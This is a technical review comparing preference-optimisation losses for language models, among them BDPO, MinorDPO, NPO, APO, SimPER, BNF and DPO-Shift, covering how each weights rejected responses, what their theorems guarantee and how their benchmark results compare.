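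The second consequence is that in a long response, a small fall in each token's probability can nearly eliminate the rejected term's effect. The ratio r compares the probabilities of whole responses, so changes per token multiply. In a 200-token response, a fall of 1.1% in each token's probability brings r to 0.1, and a fall of 2.3% brings it to 0.01, where the rejected term has practically no effect. DPO's weight halves only after a fall of about 5% per token, when BDPO's gate is already below 0.00002.

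Changing λ shifts this point less than one might expect. The gate can also be written as

k = σ( log r + log[ λ/(1 − λ) ] )

so λ only adds a constant to the rejected log-ratio. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 lets the response lose another 2.2 in log-probability before the gate reaches the same value, which is again about 1.1% per token over 200 tokens. To keep the gate half open until DPO's own weight has halved, λ would have to be about 0.99998. For a one-word answer, on the other hand, an r of 0.1 means a tenfold drop in that word's probability, and the gate closes gradually. The same λ is thus a mild limit on short answers and nearly an off switch for long ones.

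### When the two gradients overlap

Yuan and colleagues' analysis of gradient entanglement shows how the gate affects similar responses. In the earlier numerical example, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 4 − 5k per step and the rejected response's by 5 − 9k.

BDPO with λ = 0.5 starts at k = 0.5, where both responses gain. As the rejected response rises above its reference probability, r exceeds 1 and k increases. The rejected response stops rising when k reaches 5/9, at r = 1.25, while the chosen response is still gaining 1.2 per step. If the gradients kept these sizes, training would leave the rejected response 25% more likely than at the start.

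With λ = 0.9, the rejected response would settle at 14% of its starting probability instead. The chosen response would lose a little probability at first, until r had fallen to 0.44, and then gain. A higher λ pushes the rejected response lower but causes some early displacement. The choice of λ matters most when the rejected response is one the model should not give at all, such as compliance with an unsafe request. Real gradients change during training, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not predict where a particular pair will end up.

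### What the theorems guarantee

Cho and colleagues prove two theorems for a dataset with a single preference pair.

The first result is that the loss reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected response has probability 0, which maximises the ratio π(y_w | x) / π_mix(y_l | x). DPO has no such unique optimum, because a vanishing rejected probability is enough to minimise its loss.

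This theorem is weaker than it looks, because probabilities sum to one, so giving the chosen response a probability of 1 already forces every other response to zero. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone has the same optimum. A policy that always gives the same answer is also very far from the reference model, although staying close to that model is one of the two goals Cho and colleagues set for BDPO. In practice, training has to end well before the optimum, and the theorem does not describe how the policy changes on the way there.

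The second theorem does describe the route. If the policy starts at the reference model and every step lowers the loss, then

π(y_w | x) ≥ (1 − λ) π_ref(y_w | x)

The proof takes one line. A loss no higher than at the start means a margin of at least zero, so the chosen response's ratio to its reference probability is at least λr + 1 − λ, which is at least 1 − λ. (The steps may even raise the loss now and then, provided it stays at or below its starting value.)

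In the example, DPO's loss fell to 0.517 when the chosen probability halved to 0.2 and the rejected one dropped to 0.001. BDPO's loss for the same change is 0.694, slightly above its starting value, so lowering both probabilities this way no longer reduces the loss. The guarantee is strict for a 200-token response. At λ = 0.5, the log-probability of the whole response can fall by at most 0.69, which is a drop in probability of about 0.35% per token.

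Training averages the loss over thousands of pairs, so the guarantee no longer holds for each pair. Suppose two pairs have rejected responses whose probabilities are already close to zero. One chosen response has gained 20 in log-probability, and the other has lost 5, making it 148 times less likely. With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, the two losses are 0.119 and 0.932. Their average is 0.525, well below the starting value of 0.693.

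A weaker guarantee holds for the average over the training pairs. Because −log σ is convex, an average loss at or below its starting value implies an average margin of at least zero. The average chosen log-ratio then cannot be lower than log(1 − λ), or −0.69 at λ = 0.5. For DPO, the same reasoning shows only that the average log-ratio has fallen no further for chosen responses than for rejected ones, where it can fall without limit. The guarantee does not extend to held-out pairs or to other responses the model might write.

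### The toy task and the long run

Cho and colleagues first compared the losses on a small network that chose among four responses to each of four prompts. One response per prompt was chosen, one was rejected and the other two did not appear in the data. They included two baselines that protect the chosen response directly: DPO+NLL, which adds a supervised term for it, and DPOP, which penalises a fall below its reference probability. The published figure in Cho and colleagues gives these final probabilities for the chosen response:

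| Prompt | Reference | DPO | DPOP | DPO+NLL | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

DPO reduced the chosen response's probability to nearly zero on the second prompt and by half on the fourth. On both prompts, one unseen response took most of the probability (0.93 and 0.83). The reference model had already favoured that response slightly, which fits the squeezing effect. But it was the chosen response for the first prompt, so the network may have carried over what it learned there.

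BDPO raised the probability of the chosen response on all four prompts, but the probabilities of the rejected responses still fell from about 0.2 to 0.02 or less. A floor on a rejected response's score evidently does not stop its probability from falling as other responses become more likely. DPO+NLL did about as well as BDPO on this task, so the result does not show that limiting the rejected response's score works better than rewarding the chosen response.

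The second experiment trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on about 640 pairs, or 1% of UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The learning rate was at least 50 times higher than in the main experiments, so this run was a stress test. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, and the rejected ones lost more. Under the other three methods, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it.

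The methods differed more in their distance from the reference model. Cho and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 372 for DPO, 347 for DPO+NLL, 240 for DPOP and 177 for BDPO. Even BDPO's divergence is large. The gap between DPO+NLL and BDPO is consistent with the formulas, since DPO+NLL's supervised weight stays constant while BDPO's shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely.

They also printed each model's answer to one question, which asked for X if X² + 3 = 12. The reference model reached X² = 9 and then started repeating itself. The DPO and DPO+NLL models repeated fragments of equations, and the DPOP model answered 0.8. The BDPO model gave the correct answer, 3 or −3, but wrote a wrong equation along the way. One question is only anecdotal evidence, but the answers show how much the long training had damaged the other models.

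The summed probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO and held steady under BDPO. Cho and colleagues infer that DPO moves probability to responses outside the data. This is clearly true in the toy task. But for real responses with probabilities around 10⁻⁶⁰, the pair itself can lose only a negligible amount, so the inference depends on the assumption, which they call likely, that similar responses lose probability too.

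### Benchmark results

For the main comparison, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses and then applied each preference loss. They trained on UltraFeedback before testing on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as a required format, and on UltraInteract before testing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. IFEval scores here are the average of four accuracy measures.

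| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO (λ = 0.5) | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO came first in every column. On the smaller model, it also beat several other losses on IFEval. The best of these, SPPO, scored 26.57.

The differences are small for tests of this size. IFEval's strictest measure counts a prompt only if the response follows all its instructions. On that measure, the small model solved 115 of the 541 prompts with BDPO and 101 with DPO, while the 7B model solved 376 and 362. BDPO's lead is 14 prompts, or 2.6 percentage points, at both sizes. If the two methods' results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 2.4 points for the small model and 2.8 for the 7B model. Because both methods were tested on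 the same prompts, a paired comparison could be more precise, but a 14-prompt lead would be statistically significant only if their results differed on no more than about 50 of the 541 prompts.

GSM8K is a larger test, but the 2.5-point gap there is not decisive either. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports GSM8K scores near 38% with an uncertainty of about 1.3 points each, and scores near 30% have a similar uncertainty. The difference between two such scores therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

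These figures account only for the random selection of test questions. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between random seeds. They also reported each method's score at its best combination of learning rate and number of epochs, and picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. All three comparisons favour BDPO over DPO, which is some evidence of a real gain, though its size is uncertain. The gain may also depend on the Qwen family, the only one they tested.

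They then varied λ on the small model with everything else fixed. BDPO beat DPO on both benchmarks at every value they tried, and λ = 0.5 did best overall. They conclude that BDPO is robust to the choice of λ. The gate formula may explain this more simply, because for long responses any λ in the middle of the range turns off the rejected term after a similar, very small fall per token.

The informative control would be to set λ = 0, so that the loss uses only the chosen response. Cho and colleagues call this extreme generally undesirable, and their main results tables omit it. If it scored close to BDPO, that would mean the benefit comes from weighted fine-tuning and the brief early push against the rejected response adds little.

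### MinorDPO: a hard clip at the reference

An earlier method puts the floor exactly at the reference probability. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, proposed MinorDPO, whose margin is

m = β · ( log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − max(0, log r) )

This loss is the same as DPO's while the rejected response is more likely than under the reference model. Once it is less likely, the maximum is zero and the response no longer affects the loss. Xie and colleagues proposed this because they were concerned about drift. In their DPO runs with β between 0.02 and 0.2, both responses lost probability in every run, and the changes were smaller at higher β. They argue that β in DPO acts through the coefficient β σ(−m), which changes the size of the updates, and so differs from the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They stop penalizing the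 rejected response below its reference probability to bring the loss closer to the original reinforcement learning objective, and this adds no new constant to tune.

BDPO at λ = 0.5 is a smoothed version of MinorDPO. Its floored score is log(1 + r) − log 2, and log(1 + r) is the standard smooth approximation to max(0, log r). The gates compare as follows:

| r | DPO | BDPO (λ = 0.5) | MinorDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
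| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

Every pair starts at r = 1, where MinorDPO's gate jumps. The derivative there is undefined, so the first update depends on how the software computes the maximum. In PyTorch, `relu` gives a gate of 0, `clamp` gives 1, and `maximum` gives 0.5. This choice hardly affects later updates, because r then differs from 1.

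Both of Cho and colleagues' theorems carry over to MinorDPO, and the second becomes stronger. For a single pair, a loss at or below its starting value requires the chosen log-ratio to be at least max(0, log r), so the chosen response can't fall below its reference probability. In the example with overlapping gradients, the rejected response gains 5 per step when the gate is closed and loses 4 when it is open. With small steps, it would therefore stay close to its reference probability, whereas under BDPO it would settle 25% higher. For pairs without overlap, MinorDPO stops pushing the rejected response down once it is slightly less likely than under the reference model, while BDPO keeps pushing it down with decreasing strength.

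In the only direct comparison, MinorDPO scored lower than BDPO despite its stronger guarantee. Cho and colleagues measured 26.05 for MinorDPO and 27.15 for BDPO on IFEval with the small model. Under the strictest measure, the difference is nine prompts, which is too few to rank the two methods. Xie and colleagues compared MinorDPO with DPO and DPOP on GSM8K but give the scores only as plots. They also warn that MinorDPO can underfit, as one would expect from a loss that stops using a rejected response almost at once.

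A clip can also be set lower, so that the rejected response's score falls by a fixed amount before the response drops out of the loss. *TSO* (2024) describes such a loss, with separate limits for the chosen and rejected responses. Early in training it behaved like DPO, because neither response had reached its limit. Later the rejected responses began to drop out of the loss, and the chosen responses' log-ratios began to rise. Raising the limit for rejected responses increased the margin, but both responses generally ended with lower log-ratios.

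## Losses that level off or stop pushing

BDPO and MinorDPO keep DPO's loss but change how the rejected response is scored in it. Other methods replace the loss. Some of these losses flatten as the rejected response becomes less likely, and others stop at a target margin. All of them have a lower bound, but several flatten later than DPO's loss, so they do less to limit how far the rejected response's probability falls than the bound suggests.

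### A push that never fades

The simplest way to train against a response is to minimise its log-likelihood, log π(y_l | x). Researchers call this gradient ascent, because it climbs the loss that ordinary training descends. The rejected weight stays at 1 throughout. For a single token with probability π and logit z,

∂ log π / ∂z = 1 − π

Supervised fine-tuning and training that lowers a rejected token's log-probability have the same derivative with respect to the token's logit, but with opposite signs. The derivative's size is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so updates shrink as fine-tuning makes a token likely and grow as training makes a rejected token unlikely. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, describe this growth as positive feedback and blame it for the collapse of models trained to lower a token's probability this way.

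The derivative's growth is limited. It rises from 0.01 to almost 1 for a token that starts at a probability of 0.99, but only from 0.9 to 0.999 for the rejected response in the running example, which starts at 0.1. The bigger problem is that the derivative never shrinks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that a step on a response the model no longer gives still moves the logit by a roughly constant amount. The model therefore keeps drifting for as long as training continues.

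DPO's shared coefficient, β σ(−m), is meant to prevent this. Mao and colleagues argue that it often fails on mathematics data, where two solutions may differ in one token. In their example, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If both started equally likely, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.28 and the coefficient is still 86% of its starting value. (They put the log-likelihood gap at 1.2, the base-10 logarithm of 16, but DPO uses the natural logarithm, 2.8.) A higher β would make the coefficient shrink sooner on this pair, but too soon on pairs whose responses differ throughout.

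### Bidirectional Negative Feedback

Mao and colleagues' answer, the Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss, gives every token its own brake. It is a cross-entropy loss averaged over the response's tokens, with its sign reversed for rejected responses. Ordinary cross-entropy has a target of 1 for the token that appears in the response and 0 for all others. In BNF, the target for that token is

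f = min( π / π_ref, 1 )

The remaining 1 − f goes to the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, and the program treats all these targets as constants when it computes the gradient. Apart from a division by the response's length, the derivative on the token's logit then has the size

π (1 − π_ref) / π_ref if π is below π_ref, and 1 − π otherwise

This is largest at the reference probability and falls linearly in both directions. The loss has no β to tune and uses individual responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

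Dividing the logit derivative by 1 − π gives a token's rejected weight. Below the reference probability, this weight is the token's odds, π/(1 − π), divided by its odds under the reference model. A one-word answer whose probability drops from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore keeps about 1% of its starting weight. If a 200-token response becomes a hundred times less likely and the drop is spread evenly, each token loses only 2.3% of its probability. A token that started at 0.5 then keeps 96% of its weight, and one that started at 0.9 keeps 81%. BDPO's gate depends on the probability of the whole response, so it would have nearly closed by then.

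BNF also reduces the weight on chosen tokens as their odds fall, which can do harm because it weakens the push that would reverse likelihood displacement. If a chosen token has fallen to a tenth of its reference odds, BNF pushes it back up with only a tenth of the weight.

### Losses that flatten out

Unlikelihood training is the oldest of these methods. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. It minimises −log(1 − π) for an unwanted token, which gives a rejected weight of π/(1 − π) and a logit derivative of π, so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely. (The "unlikelihood" baseline in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments minimised log π instead.) The method works token by token, and if it were applied to a whole response with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the weight would be about 10⁻⁶⁰ from the first step. BNF is closely related.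 Below the reference probability, its weight on a rejected token is the unlikelihood weight divided by that weight's starting value.

The other losses in this family use the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference model. We write r for the rejected response's ratio, as before, and r_w for the chosen response's ratio.

**Negative Preference Optimization (NPO)** comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues had texts to forget but no better ones to put in their place, so they dropped the chosen response from DPO's loss:

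L = (2/β) log( 1 + r^β ), with rejected weight 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

NPO's weight starts at 1 and fades to zero. The smaller β is, the longer the weight stays near 1, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For two-class logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away from the starting model in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps therefore adds only a fixed distance under NPO.

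Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors, with Llama-2-7B-chat. A method passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the resulting model's answers about the forgotten authors from those of a model never trained on them. When forgetting 1% of the authors, the smallest task, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then collapsed, while NPO reached a stable plateau. When forgetting 10%, only NPO with an added loss on positive examples, the data to be kept, passed the test and preserved most of the model's general ability. Giving the added loss more weight, up to a point, also improved forgetting. They suspect that this loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

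**Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO)** also works with single labelled responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give a version for pairs:

L = −σ( β log r_w − β KL ) − σ( β KL − β log r )

Here KL is the policy's divergence from the reference model, and log r is the rejected response's log-ratio. With KL held constant in the gradient, the rejected response's weight is β s(1 − s), where s = σ(β log r − β KL). This weight peaks when log r equals KL. If a response has lost probability, its log r falls further below KL as KL grows, so it gets less weight.

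**APO-zero**, a form of Anchored Preference Optimization, is D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' own proposal. It replaces the moving anchor with zero:

L = −σ( β log r_w ) + σ( β log r ), with rejected weight β s(1 − s), where s = σ( β log r )

Each response's weight depends only on its own log-ratio, whereas DPO's shared coefficient depends on the gap between the two. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that both responses have lost 60 in log-probability. DPO's margin is zero, so it keeps pushing the rejected response down at full strength. APO-zero's rejected weight has dropped to 1% of its starting value. If the chosen response has lost only 20, APO-zero gives the rejected response about 2% of the chosen one's weight, while DPO still weights them equally. The chosen weight fades too, though, in this case to 42% of its starting value. (Pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong can lose weight in the same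 way, which matters when labels are wrong.)

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed a companion loss, APO-down, for data whose chosen responses are worse than the model's own. It lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected response's probability more.

**SimPER** has neither a reference model nor a β. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, take the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, p, and minimise

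L = −p_w + p_l, with rejected weight p_l / T_l

where T_l is the rejected response's length. The weight is small from the start for responses that the model finds unlikely, which should reduce the squeezing effect. During training, however, it fades very slowly on long responses. Halving it requires halving the typical token probability, which makes a 200-token response about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. DPO's weight at β = 0.1 halves after a 59,000-fold change.

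**Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO)** starts from a different theory. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, interpret DPO as maximising an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and replace that estimate with a more stable one. The result is

L = log( 1 + r_w^−β ) + ½ log( 1 + r_w^β ) + ½ log( 1 + r^β )

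The last term of MIO's loss is NPO's loss on a different scale, with rejected weight ½β r^β / (1 + r^β). The two chosen terms act in opposite directions. Their combined weight starts at β/4 and rises towards β if the chosen response loses probability, so MIO, unlike BNF or APO-zero, counters displacement more strongly as the displacement gets worse.

The combined weight reaches zero at r_w^β = 2, and beyond that point training lowers the probability of the chosen response. Lv and colleagues first present the loss with β = 1, where this happens once the chosen response is only twice as likely as under the reference model. With β = 0.1, it happens once the response is about 1,000 times as likely, which for a 200-token response is an average increase of about 3.5% in each token's probability.

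Their explanation of the rejected term is less convincing. They say MIO keeps suppressing the rejected response forcefully because the derivative with respect to its probability goes to infinity. That derivative diverges only for β below 1, and, as in DPO, the divergence does not appear in the gradient with respect to the parameters. In that gradient, the rejected weight goes to zero for any positive β.

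### Losses with a target margin

Two older losses stop when the pair is far enough apart. SLiC-HF has a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and then stays at zero:

L = max( 0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x) )

The hinge loss gives both responses a weight of 1 until the chosen one leads by δ in log-probability, and 0 after that. It uses no reference model, so a pair whose chosen response already leads by δ contributes nothing to the loss. The full method also adds a supervised term.

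Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) has a squared loss. With h as the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one,

L = ( h − 1/(2β) )², with rejected weight 2 · ( 1/(2β) − h )

At β = 0.1, the target for the gap h is 5. Lowering the probability of each token in a 200-token rejected response by about 2.5% is enough to reach it. If h exceeds the target, the weight becomes negative and training narrows the gap again.

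Both losses limit the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but not how far the rejected response's log-probability can fall. If the chosen response loses 100 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 105, IPO's loss at β = 0.1 is zero, the same as if the chosen response had not changed and the rejected one had lost 5. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that displacement also occurs under IPO.

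### How much of the push remains

The table compares the losses on the running example, where the chosen response stays at 0.4 and the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.001, so r = 0.01. It gives the share of the starting rejected weight that remains. Shares are easier to compare than the weights themselves because AdamW, a common optimiser for this kind of training, largely cancels differences in the overall scale of the loss, as Zhang and colleagues note. The last column applies the same r to a 200-token response.

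| Loss | Left for a one-word answer | Left for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% |
| APO-zero, β = 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| KTO, β = 0.1, KL = 0 | 95% | 95% |
| KTO, β = 0.1, KL = 10 | 61% | 61% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 77% | 77% |
| NPO or MIO, β = 0.1 | 77% | 77% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 8% | 8% |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 2% | 2% |
| MIO, β = 1 | 2% | 2% |
| SimPER | 1% | 98% |
| BNF | 1% | 81–96% for typical tokens |
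| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 1% | 1% of a weight near 10⁻⁶⁰ |

For SLiC-HF, the remaining weight depends on δ. The gap in the example grows from 1.4 to 6.0, so all of the weight remains if δ is above 6.0 and none remains if δ is below 6.0.

In this example the chosen response does not move, so NPO matches DPO exactly. At the same β, APO-zero always leaves a larger fraction of the rejected weight than NPO does, up to twice as much for a response that has fallen very far. Replacing DPO with APO-zero therefore weakens the restraint on the rejected response here. APO-zero has an advantage only when the chosen response is also falling.

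A loss can have a lower bound and still barely reduce the gradient. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to a lower bound that exists for any finite β. At β = 0.001 the bound still exists, but 99.8% of the gradient weight remains at r = 0.01, so the update is practically gradient ascent. At β = 0.9, the value used in the NPO experiments of *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), 3% remains at the same r.

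β sets how far a rejected response's log-probability must fall before the loss flattens. With the chosen response's log-probability fixed, the weight on the rejected response halves in DPO, NPO and MIO when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 1.1/β. In APO-zero, it halves after a fall of 1.8/β. For a 200-token response at β = 0.1, the average per-token probability has fallen by 8% at that point in APO-zero, compared with 5% in the other three.

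### Benchmark results

Mao and colleagues compared BNF with six other losses on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and with two of the six on Gemma-2-9B. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct include GSM8K and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge model compares each answer with GPT-4's. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model.

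| Method | Arena-Hard win rate, corrected for length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9 | 78.5 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| IPO | 50.1 | 79.9 |
| KTO | 45.4 | 78.8 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 |

BNF lost little mathematical ability and still gained more on Arena-Hard than any method except DPO. The pattern did not hold on Mistral-7B, where BNF scored 39.7 on GSM8K against DPO's 42.2, and on Gemma-2-9B all the scores were within a point of each other. Mao and colleagues base their claim that BNF strikes the best balance on its average rank across eight columns, which was the best on all three models. But a lead of 0.1 points improves a method's rank as much as a lead of 10, and four of the eight columns come from only two chat benchmarks.

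Training with BNF on one response per prompt instead of two lowered the Arena-Hard score from 54.8 to 49.3 but raised the GSM8K score from 77.0 to 80.1, above the original model's.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 epochs at β = 0.1 on several kinds of pairs. For the kind they call CLAIR, the model wrote an answer and GPT-4-turbo revised it as little as possible to produce the chosen response. They tested every epoch's model on two sets of questions from MixEval-Hard, on which the untrained model scored about 41%:

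| Training on CLAIR pairs | First set, best epoch | First set, average | Second set, best epoch | Second set, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |

APO-zero's 7-point advantage on the first set shrinks to less than 1 point on the second. Choosing the best epoch by its test score also inflates the result. The averages avoid that problem, and APO-zero is still ahead on both sets.

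CLAIR pairs had the most similar responses of the four kinds, so they were the most likely to have gradient entanglement. APO-zero's separate weights should reduce this problem, because they favour the chosen response once the rejected one has fallen further. But training with APO-zero can still lower scores when the pairs are bad. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch, even the best APO-zero model lost 1.7 points on the first set and 4.85 on the second, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses gained 2.45 and 5.05.

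The closest comparison for SimPER is SimPO, which also averages over tokens and has no reference model. Xiao and colleagues trained four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with each method. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark with a model as judge, SimPER's length-corrected win rate was 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's. On GSM8K, the Llama-3-8B base model scored 51.0 with SimPER, 38.7 with DPO and 31.5 with SimPO. SimPER still lowered the probability of the chosen responses, though less than any SimPO setting Xiao and colleagues tried.

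They also removed the averaging over tokens, which cut the same model's GSM8K score to 44.3. Based on the formula, this is probably because each response is then weighted by its whole probability, so long responses barely affect training.

The training curves are the most direct evidence for MIO. When Lv and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with MIO, the chosen responses gained probability relative to the reference model and the rejected ones lost a little, whereas both lost probability with DPO. MIO also came first on five of eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but two of those leads were 0.03 points, and a third was 0.21% against 0.19% on a test where every model scored near zero.

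Xiao and colleagues trained the same base model on the same dataset, so their GSM8K scores provide a check on Lv and colleagues':

| Method | Xiao and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8 | 36.5 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 39.2 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 3.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| Own method | 33.0 (SimPER) | 40.2 (MIO) |

The two scores for DPO differ by almost 15 points, and those for IPO by 23. Tuning and test procedures evidently matter as much as the choice of loss, so a new method's lead over its baselines in a single paper is weak evidence that the method is better. KTO came first in both columns, ahead of each paper's own method, but SimPER and BNF both clearly beat it on chat.

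### Use in a released model

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how the company built an open model with 3 billion parameters, using APO after supervised fine-tuning. The team trained on an existing preference dataset and on new pairs for the model's reasoning mode. In the new pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The team reports that APO was more stable than DPO and did better in internal comparisons, but gives no figures for either claim.

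*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), an informal summary of Hugging Face's later training guide, identifies the variant as APO-zero and reports gains of 15 to 20 percentage points over the supervised fine-tuned model on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. This comparison measures the benefit of preference training as a whole, and DPO might have produced much of the same gain.

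## Scaling down the rejected gradient as training proceeds

A more direct way to weaken the push on rejected responses is to keep an existing loss and multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor f, usually between 0 and 1. With r_w and r again standing for the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities relative to the reference model, DPO's margin becomes

m = β · ( log r_w − f · log r )

The chosen weight is still β σ(−m), and the rejected weight is f times that. Some methods use one f for all pairs, and others set it for each pair or each token. Setting f per pair or per token takes more computation and tuning, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than a constant f with the same average. Few of the experiments include that comparison.

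### One factor for all pairs

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the same f for every pair. It either stays constant or changes linearly during training, rising to 1 or falling from 1. They compared one step of this method with one DPO step from the same model. In the notation of gradient entanglement, the factor adds

(1 − f) · C · ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

to the change in the chosen log-probability, and

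(1 − f) · C · ( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² )

to the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities. (They state the second result for a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive.) When the two gradients overlap, the first expression is positive and the second is usually negative, so a smaller f makes the chosen response more probable but narrows the gap. In the earlier numerical example, f = 0.8 stops the chosen response from losing probability, and the gap grows by 2.2 per step instead of 3.

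For Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the first expression was positive on 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs and the second was negative on 82%. On the remaining 29% of pairs, where the gradients point in opposing directions, a factor below 1 makes both quantities worse. Yang and colleagues suggest a factor above 1 for those pairs but did not test it pair by pair. When they set f to 1.05 for all pairs, the model soon produced unreadable text.

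The margin formula may explain this. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the log-probability of each response falls by 100. DPO's margin does not change. With f = 0.95, the margin falls by 0.5, which raises the loss. With f = 1.05, it rises by 0.5, so training can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely. A factor slightly below 1 therefore discourages both probabilities from falling together. At f = 0.99, the chosen responses were visibly more probable than under DPO, while the share of pairs with a positive margin hardly changed.

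At f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so these figures correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05. This is strong evidence of less displacement, but it does not show that the model's own answers improved. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions with GPT-4o as judge, the scores were mixed:

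| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
| f falling from 1 to 0.75 | 6.61 | 6.74 |

Of the 16 settings that Yang and colleagues tried, seven beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. Llama's score dropped by 0.3 between f = 0.9 and f = 0.95, then rose slightly at f = 1, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. Small factors were more clearly harmful. At f = 0.5, Llama kept about half of DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen kept about a quarter.

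Yang and colleagues also found that lowering f gradually from 1 to 0.75 balanced accuracy and chosen probability better than a constant 0.75. But the falling factor averages 0.875 over the run, and on MT-Bench it did about as well as constant factors of 0.85 and 0.9, so the schedule itself may add nothing. In a separate test with a Llama judge, factors close to 1 consistently beat DPO. The judge had the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response came to it, which favours any method that keeps the chosen response probable.

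Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, combine a constant factor, the "gap adaptor" α, with a switch:

m = β · min( log r_w, −α · log r )

Only the smaller term has a gradient, so each update on a pair either raises the probability of the chosen response or lowers that of the rejected one. If both have lost probability, the update acts only on the chosen response. Training tends to keep the two terms equal, so at α = 0.3 the rejected response loses about 10 in log-probability for every 3 that the chosen one gains. A smaller α weakens each update to the rejected response, but it also lets that response's probability fall further before updates switch to the chosen one.

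The switch is useful when gradients overlap. In the numerical example, a constant f has to lie between 0.56 and 0.8 for the chosen response's probability to rise and the rejected one's to fall. With BPO at α = 0.3, the total push on the rejected response would be 0.71 times the total push on the chosen one, and every α between 0 and 1 gives a ratio in that range. For a single pair, the loss can drop below its starting value only if the chosen response has gained probability and the rejected one has lost some. This guarantee is stronger than BDPO's, but as with BDPO, averaging over many pairs removes it for each individual pair.

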